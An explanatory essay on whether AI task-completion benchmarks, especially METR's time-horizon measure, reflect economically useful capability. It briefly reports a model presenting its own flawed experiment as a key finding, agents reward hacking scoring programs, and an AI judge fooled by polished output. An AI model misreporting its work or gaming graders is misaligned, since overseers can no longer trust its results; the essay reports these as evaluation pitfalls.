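# Do task-completion benchmarks measure economically relevant capability or only coding skill?

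## What a benchmark score is taken to say about work

Researchers and AI companies compare AI systems mostly with task-completion benchmarks. Each is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for judging success on each task, and a system's score is usually the share of tasks it succeeds at. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of software tasks, but readers often use the scores to draw conclusions about paid work in general, such as which jobs AI could soon take over.

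A model can score high on a coding benchmark and still fall short of professionals on most freelance projects. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had solved 95.0% of the 500 programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that collects leaderboard results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the same model's results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that professionals had already completed. Human evaluators judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of cases. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets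 for employees, although two of the six lead its index of general capability.

These figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of work. The freelance projects took professionals 29 hours on average, and they lean towards video, 3D models and design because the index admits only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). A model that repairs Python code well may animate an advertisement badly. Whether we should expect skill at one to carry over to the other depends on assumptions about benchmarks and jobs that people seldom state separately.

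### Tasks, agents and grading

An item in SWE-bench starts from an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature in an open-source Python project such as the web framework Django. The system receives the issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests on the changed code, and the item counts as solved if they pass. Nobody checks whether the project's maintainers would want the change.

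Office work rarely comes with such tests. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI built from 44 occupations, includes a task for an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, who must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The AI system gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and delivers an Excel file. Experts compare that file with a professional's version and pick the better one or declare a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's version at least as good.

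Grading with a rubric, or list of requirements, falls between running a test program and asking an expert for an overall judgment. One task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European privacy law. A second AI model checks the answer against a list of facts it must contain.

The systems that take these tests are usually agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools. An agent opens a file or runs a command, looks at the result and chooses its next step, until it stops and submits a result. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. A score therefore reflects the model, its scaffold and its budget. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and lacked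 much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to 24 hours and $150 per project, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts.

The scoring rule matters as much as the task. Epoch's staff graded models against the same requirements they would apply to a colleague, and the two leaders at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected every one of those tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a human had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to automating the work. The unmet requirements may also include the harder ones. Other benchmarks build this strictness into the score. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a single serious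 factual error, such as citing a nonexistent case, reduces the main score for the whole piece of work to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Grading with AI is faster and cheaper than grading with people, but it can badly overstate how much work AI systems can do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of the human evaluators, about 3%. When run on newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while humans accepted 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. It included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would find the crude 3D model behind it. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so this sort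 of grading can help to compare systems.

### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists and social scientists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A student who has drilled on past exam papers may get a high mark without knowing the subject well, and Hong and colleagues count similar training of AI models among the reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic impact. Researchers call this "benchmaxxing" when it is deliberate. It can also happen unintentionally, as a main author of the time-horizon paper from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points out in a note on the paper's limits (METR, 2026). Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train a model, which tries the task repeatedly and is rewarded for success. To avoid overstating what models can do, a benchmark maker has to build more realistic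 tasks than the AI companies already have.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. A model may have learned to find and repair faults without relying on memorised answers, but that skill can still fail to carry over to a company where colleagues change the code every day and fault reports can name the wrong component. The test would still have measured a real ability, and the mistake would be assuming that the ability extends to other settings.

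Another reason to be careful with high scores is that benchmark makers mostly pick tasks that current models cannot do but may manage within a year or two, as a METR author says of his own field. A score near 100% means that models can do nearly all of the selected tasks, but it doesn't measure how much work lies outside that selection.

### What a job contains

Economists commonly describe a job as a bundle of tasks. The US government's O*NET database does this for hundreds of occupations, and OpenAI used it to choose occupations for GDPval in which people do much of the work on a computer. Jobs and benchmarks can both be described as lists of tasks, but in a job somebody also has to choose the tasks, fit them together with other people's work and answer for the result. An account manager who writes a quote, for example, also decides which clients should get one, finds out from the factory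 whether it can meet the delivery date, hears from the client that the request has changed, and takes the blame if the price is wrong.

Benchmarks understandably leave most of this out because it is expensive to include and hard to grade. Brand and Burnham observe that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all start from a single fixed prompt and end with a single set of outputs, with none of the back-and-forth through which people usually find out what a client wants. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists direct client interaction as one reason for excluding projects. Computer work is also only part of most jobs, as Ethan Mollick notes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, even though he considers Fable 5.2 almost a general intelligence for intellectual tasks on a computer.

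If AI takes over some of the tasks that make up a job, the nature of the remaining work may change. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Ronnie Chatterji, an economist at OpenAI, similarly said that the models' economic value lies in complementing workers.

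### Five claims

A person who moves from a benchmark score to a prediction about the economy usually relies on some of the following claims.

1. The tasks in benchmarks are a fair sample of the work that people do for pay.
2. A system's skill at coding predicts its skill in other domains.
3. Success on tidy tasks, with complete instructions and a clear criterion, predicts success on messy ones.
4. A system that can complete the tasks in a job can do the job.
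5. Capability turns into measurable changes in output, wages or employment.

They are logically separate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A benchmark made up entirely of software tasks is a poor sample of the economy, but it could still be informative if coding skill carries over to other work. Scores on different benchmarks do tend to move together across models, and Epoch AI relies on that correlation to combine many of them into its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether the correlation reflects some general ability or companies working on every domain before each release. The correlation is also loose enough for models to rank differently on different benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini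 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, but came second to it by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. The second margin is small, but a buyer who used the coding scores to choose an agent for business workflows would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

If skill does carry across domains, a model might do well at law, research and design when the instructions are complete, and poorly at all of them when they are not. Epoch's trial partly fits this pattern. Within a single field, models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Hong and colleagues report that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of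 runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's successor, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, though this is an impression from use and not a measurement.

A model can also complete a task in real conditions and still be far from doing the whole job. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. In the same month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch was hiring in design and other areas. This example from one small institute proves little about labour markets, but it shows how part of a job can be automated while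 the job remains.

Capability and economic effect can diverge in either direction. An employer may not use a system that could do a whole job, perhaps because the law requires a human signature or because nobody has reorganised the office around it. *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Dean Baker's (2026) review of US employment figures for November 2026, found limited evidence of an effect of AI on the labour market. That could mean either that the systems are less capable than their scores suggest or that firms are slow to use them. AI can also have economic effects before it can do complete jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. The projects in the Remote Labor Index come from the same platform, and the best agent yet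 measured on them succeeds on fewer than one in six.

### Who relies on which claim

Forecasters who extrapolate from coding tasks rely most heavily on benchmarks. They usually use METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds half the time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". These forecasters most want to measure coding because they expect AI that automates the programming in AI research to speed up progress in everything else. Their argument therefore doesn't require software to be a fair sample of all work, but it does depend on success on tidy tasks carrying over to real research and on the trend in time horizons continuing.

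The Center for AI Safety also trusts benchmarks to track automation, as long as the tasks come from paid work. It treats the rising success rate on freelance projects as a direct measure of how fast the automation of remote work is advancing. Brand and Burnham are more cautious: they expect higher scores on such benchmarks to accompany more useful systems, but ones that help with isolated tasks rather than replace whole occupations.

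METR's author is closer to this cautious position than many people who share his graph. In a note published by METR, he writes that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that anyone can hand over all shorter tasks to an AI, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. He adds that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. He does defend the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which he thinks holds even if the figure for any single model is far off.

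Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers METR's tasks contrived and objects that the human completion times come from a handful of people in METR's professional network who were paid more the longer they took. If those times are wrong, the graph's vertical axis does not measure what it is labeled as measuring, which is a failure of construct validity. Inflating every time by the same factor would not change the rate of improvement, but Witkin argues that the times for long tasks are inflated more than those for short ones, so the true curve could be much flatter.

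## How the length of coding tasks is measured

METR's time horizon expresses benchmark results in human working time, a unit people already understand. A 60% score on one benchmark and a 30% score on another have no common scale, and a benchmark that separates one year's models is often useless soon afterwards because newer models solve nearly all of it. Human working time can describe tasks of almost any difficulty. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it also seemed a suitable measure for agents, which often struggled more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. If length is a major reason agents fail, the time a person needs for a task should predict whether an agent completes it.

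### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 170 tasks from three suites. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure early models. One, which takes about three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) and offers run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks that last between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute example, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trades on past market data. The agent must write special code for a graphics processor to make the program run up to 30 times faster, while keeping all of its functions.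 The last seven tasks form RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.

The paper estimates that a task has to take about an hour before it could be a paid project in its own right. More than a third of the tasks in the suite take 30 seconds or less. These short tasks help place weak models on the scale, but they provide little evidence about whether models can do work that anyone would pay for separately.

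To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Each attempt is called a baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of its successful baselines. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas an ordinary average gives two and a half. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Twenty-one of the HCAST tasks had no baseline, so the researchers estimated their lengths themselves.

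The agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Many tasks are simply pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set a passing threshold at roughly human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the score that the human baseliners were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that scores below the threshold gets no partial credit. The researchers gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

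A scoring program can also pass a run in which the agent never did the work, for instance because the agent found a way to fool it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide the final scores. The suite has few very long tasks, so counting a handful of runs as successes instead of failures can noticeably lengthen the measured horizon of the most capable models.

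With a human time for every task and a set of passes and fails for every agent, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), or one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record.

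Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the task's length reduces the difference between the logarithms by one. A two-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the formula gives σ(−0.6), or about 35% success. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, which gives σ(1.2), or about 77%. For 80% success, σ(x) must be 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes, which means that an agent with a "one-hour horizon" would fail about one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

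This fivefold gap is typical of the models in the original study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but the gap can be much larger. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11. That corresponds to a β of about 0.4 in the formula, which makes the curve so flat that the horizon is hard to locate. Near the curve's midpoint, the success rate falls by only about ten percentage points each time task length doubles, so an error of ten points in the measured success rate would roughly double or halve the horizon.

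The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, and infers that the model does better mainly on longer tasks. This may partly be an effect of how the curve is fitted. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explains in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at easy tasks.

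Many employers would want to know the 99% horizon, but the method can't measure it reliably. For the example agent, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. A direct measurement needs many tasks of similar length. If an agent completes all of 15 such tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure. Kwa likewise says that each range of lengths needs about 300 highly diverse tasks, while the original suite had 170 in all. Scoring errors also limit the measurement, because if they affect 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model scores only 98% and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which is plausible, but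 a suite of this size is too small to test it.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes. In a sample of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, an older version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, and OpenAI's o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, although its failures came from harder tasks. At the time, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They added that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it holds for real work, which this calculation does not cover.

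Horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original estimates with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses more tasks and new software for running them. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary, reports that the update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling roughly every 110 days. The commentary predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of AI companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

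*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as of April: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Opus 4.6 estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned at the time that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound.

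In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result is a lower bound because the suite has so few harder tasks that models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would look much the same. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes how many people on social media still excitedly took the result as a sign of a take-off.

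In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus disputes that Mythos "broke" the graph. He argues that it did so only at the arbitrary 50% success level, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%. If the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, well within the suite's range. There is also room for improvement at 95%, but a 95% horizon would be very imprecise because of the same shortage of tasks that rules out a 99% horizon.

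### What a horizon in hours means

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work on its own. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour (work that one person does step by step) that a model can replace with a 50% chance of success. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. METR attributes much of this speed to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

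A manager also cannot safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. The example agent failed nearly a quarter of 15-minute tasks, and real failures are not distributed randomly across tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew in advance which tasks the model could do could delegate much of the work of this length, but the horizon alone does not identify those tasks, and without that knowledge the manager has to check all of the work.

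The lengths of separate tasks also can't be added together to make a longer task. METR points out that a thousand one-hour math problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. In a typical long task, the steps depend on one another. For example, each repair to a complex system may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent may therefore complete months' worth of separate small jobs without having a time horizon of months.

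People who know a project well are faster than the people METR timed, who knew as little about the code as the agents did. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who has worked on the code for years might need a fraction of that time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do an experienced employee's full day of work, even half of the time. METR also stresses that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, regards this as a selection effect, since only clear-cut tasks can be graded mechanically, and argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons.

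For very long tasks, it becomes unclear what a time horizon means. Most projects that last months involve several people, while all of METR's tasks are for one worker. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can take an employee's place for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do everything without feedback. He says there is no right answer because no task in the suite involves a conversation with a person.

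Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty on some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa considers price a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and says he doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Price also depends on other things, such as how urgently the client needs the work, so this is weak evidence against time as a measure of difficulty. It is still a reason to be cautious about converting a time horizon into money, because the higher-paying jobs in this set were not reliably harder for the model.

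### Are the human times right?

The accuracy of the vertical axis of METR's graph depends on the times recorded for its baseliners, which Witkin criticizes more strongly than anything else. METR did not comment before his article appeared. Kwa's note covers several of the same points without mentioning him. Some errors in the times affect only the level of the horizons, while those that grow with task length also affect the doubling time.

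METR times people only when they succeed, which is a questionable choice. On the longer suites, HCAST and RE-Bench, the baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa says that METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a patient leaves a study early. It would treat a failed attempt of five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Kwa acknowledges that this would make the measured tasks longer. Longer tasks would raise the AI models' horizons, so METR's choice makes the models look less capable, whereas Witkin complains that the measured times make them look more capable than they are.

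The baseliners' failures also mean that they would have a 50% horizon of their own if METR scored them in the same way as the agents. Since they failed about half of their attempts, that horizon would fall within the range of task lengths in the suite. The people METR timed did not come close to completing every eight-hour task, which matters when judging an AI that completes half of them. Their failure rate probably overstates the difficulty for professionals in general, because some of them may have given up on tasks they would have finished at work, with more at stake and a colleague to ask.

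Witkin objects that under hourly pay, the average baseliner earned more by going slower. Baseliners received $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success worth half their hourly rate times the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest got a further bonus at the full rate, but Witkin argues that this didn't change the incentive for the average baseliner, because only one person could win it.

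This holds for some baseliners but not for all. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would win a $320 prize for being fastest. An extra hour earns another $80, so it raises their expected pay only if it lowers their chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. Someone with little hope of being fastest therefore gains by taking longer, but someone close to winning may lose. The prize grows with the length of the task, so the threshold for working a quarter longer is also 25 points on an eight-hour task. There is thus no obvious reason why the scheme would stretch long tasks proportionally more than short ones. If the pay inflated the times, it probably affected the level of the horizons much more than their trend.

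Unfamiliarity with the code makes a larger difference. When METR timed its engineers on problems in their own software, they were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Witkin takes this as proof that the baselines are inflated, and METR acknowledges on its page that they probably overestimate the time an expert would need at work. This is an error if readers take the horizon to describe an experienced employee, as many do, but the contractors' times are appropriate for a company choosing between an agent and a freelancer who has never seen the code.

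### Does the trend survive?

Witkin argues for a flatter curve on the grounds that experts would shorten the long tasks most. He also cites evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answer. If this takes five minutes, it doubles the length of a task that would otherwise take five minutes and adds about 1% to an eight-hour one. Correcting for it would shorten the horizons of older models, which could do only short tasks, and make the growth since then steeper.

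Neither bias would change the long-run trend much, because the trend covers such a wide range of horizons. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times in just over six years, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, or once every six to seven months. If METR's times for long tasks were five times too long and its times for short tasks were correct, o3's true horizon would be 22 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled between nine and ten times, or about once every eight months. A tenfold error would lengthen the doubling time only to about nine months. Kwa makes the same argument in general terms, and Kwa and colleagues found that random errors in the human times made little difference to their extrapolation.

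Witkin correctly points out that the confidence intervals on METR's graph leave out errors in the human times, because METR resamples the tasks and runs but holds each task's length fixed. The random errors in the extrapolation test partly make up for this omission, but they cannot reveal a bias that all baseliners share. The calculation above suggests that such a bias would have to be very large to overturn the six-year trend, though a smaller one would be enough to overturn a trend over a shorter period.

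Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks in particular, relative to the times of METR's contractors, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too fast. If they are right, errors in human times were enough to halve a doubling time measured over about a year. The experiment confirms that horizons grew exponentially on another set of tasks, but it also supports Witkin's point that errors which vary with task length can distort the rate.

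The same problem could distort estimates of the recent acceleration. Lee's figures imply two doublings in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the times for the longest tasks are too long by a factor of two relative to those for three-hour tasks, there was only one doubling, and the pace was no faster than the old trend. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines. Time Horizon 1.1 helps by adding longer tasks, but METR still has no reliable completion times for some tasks and instead uses experts' estimates or times from quality tests.

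Around 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST suite have solutions on the internet, and models may have seen them in training. Of the 46 task families in METR's benchmark, Witkin matched 35 to their descriptions and found that 11 had tasks with public solutions and another 10 had tasks that were themselves public. A model that remembers a solution gets a longer time horizon than its skill alone would produce. If newer models have memorized more solutions than older ones, part of the apparent growth in time horizons comes from memory. It is unknown how many successes came from remembered solutions. The best evidence against a large effect is METR's trial on its own unpublished software issues, where agents did about as well as expected from contractors' times, but that set was very small.

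The shortage of long tasks may be the most serious of these problems for current models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Only 14 took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. One or two more successes in that range could noticeably change a model's ranking. An AI company that trained its models on similar security and machine-learning problems could also lengthen their horizons without making the models much better at anything else. Kwa defends the small number of tasks by saying that METR preferred a few good ones to many poor ones. He thinks there were enough at first but says the number is becoming a problem.

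METR has since turned partly to other measures. Its 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not require timing humans on tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This supports a real acceleration, at least for one company's models on the index's benchmarks. Two weeks later, METR published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with the time-horizon diagnostics in an appendix. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

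## Do coding scores hold on messier software work?

METR's timed tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Programmers at work often have neither. Kwa and colleagues noticed in the agents' transcripts that agents did worse when they had no easy way to check their answers. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to identify a hidden function and penalized every probe. Agents also tended to guess instead of looking things up. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that documented an interface, but even successful agents usually began by inventing addresses and read the file only after getting an error.

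### Sixteen messiness factors

To see whether this was a general pattern, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors", features of real work that they expected to make tasks harder for AI. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has, from 0 to 16.

One factor is whether a task allows irreversible mistakes. A task qualifies if a professional at the 20th percentile of the field would have more than a one-in-five chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the highest achievable score. Other factors are limited resources, such as an answer checker the agent can consult only a few times, and a dynamic environment, which changes even when the agent does nothing. Causes can also be hard to identify. An agent trying to speed up a network of computers that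 sometimes slows down by itself can't easily tell whether its latest change caused a slowdown. Another factor is unstated requirements that a client would take for granted. A small language model could meet every stated accuracy target and still be useless because it needs a minute to produce each fragment of a word.

The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected for the task's length. A task with eight factors would therefore have a success rate nearly 40 points lower than an average task of the same length.

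The estimate is only usable within the range of the sample. At the same rate, going from 3 factors to 12 would lower success rates by 73 points, putting most at zero or below, so the relationship can't be linear over the whole range. The effect may also differ for other models. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time, and they expect the score to work less well for models released long before or after.

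Making a task messier can hurt people more than AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question referred to the "AR report", but the document was named "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly. This was a single task, but it suggests that what seems messy to a person may not be what makes a task hard for a model.

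### A lower level or a slower trend?

Witkin thinks METR's main result should have been a different graph, which shows that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take at least a minute. METR regards messier tasks as closer to real work. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the trend over time. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both messier and tidier tasks.

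Task length probably explains much of Witkin's 30% ceiling. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and the 40-point rise, which seems to conflict with that ceiling, covers only the short ones, where success must have ended at 40% or more. The penalty of 8 points per factor is better evidence for his underlying point because it compares tasks of the same length. It implies that a horizon measured on mostly tidy tasks overstated what the models of early 2025 could do on messier ones.

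Forecasts depend much more on whether AI improves more slowly on messy tasks than on whether it currently performs worse on them. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if the long-run trend continued from o1's 39-minute horizon, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon to allow for messiness would delay that date by about 0.6 years. If horizons instead took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years. The parallel trends on more and less messy tasks are evidence against the longer delay, at least for tasks like METR's.

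Neither result covers the messiest real work, because the sample contains none of it. The "messier" tasks are the upper half of a set that averages 3.2 of the 16 messiness factors, so most of them lack most of the factors. None requires the agent to cooperate or compete with another agent, and very few penalize a single mistake. The trends could also diverge outside the sample because AI companies train models on tasks that a program can grade, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models may therefore be better at such tasks than at others. A program can grade every task in METR's suite, messy or tidy, so comparing the two halves would not reveal this gap.

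### Newcomers and maintainers

Much software work also depends on what Kwa and colleagues call context, which is information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description or known to most outside experts. A maintainer, a programmer who looks after a project and decides which changes to accept, may guess the cause of a fault from similar past faults and know which part of the code to open. The maintainer also knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Maintainers are therefore high-context workers, while the contractors METR timed were low-context workers, who had the skills but didn't know the projects.

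METR compared the two groups in a trial on its own software, using five recent issues. One issue described two separate jobs, so METR split it, making six tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each task at least five times. Maintainers scored the results as if a colleague had submitted them, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could merge (add to the project's main code) as it stood.

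Issue 11, the simplest for the maintainers, was to add short comments to ten Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, while a contractor needed 93 minutes and still left some small flaws. None of the three models' roughly 30 attempts fully succeeded.

The maintainer's time would have been a very poor predictor of o1's result, which was failure on all eight attempts. With the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier example, METR's formula gives a model with o1's horizon an 86% chance of completing a five-minute task, the maintainer's time, and a 32% chance of completing a 93-minute task, the contractor's time. Eight failures would be almost inexplicable if the chance of success were 86%, and merely unlucky if it were 32%.

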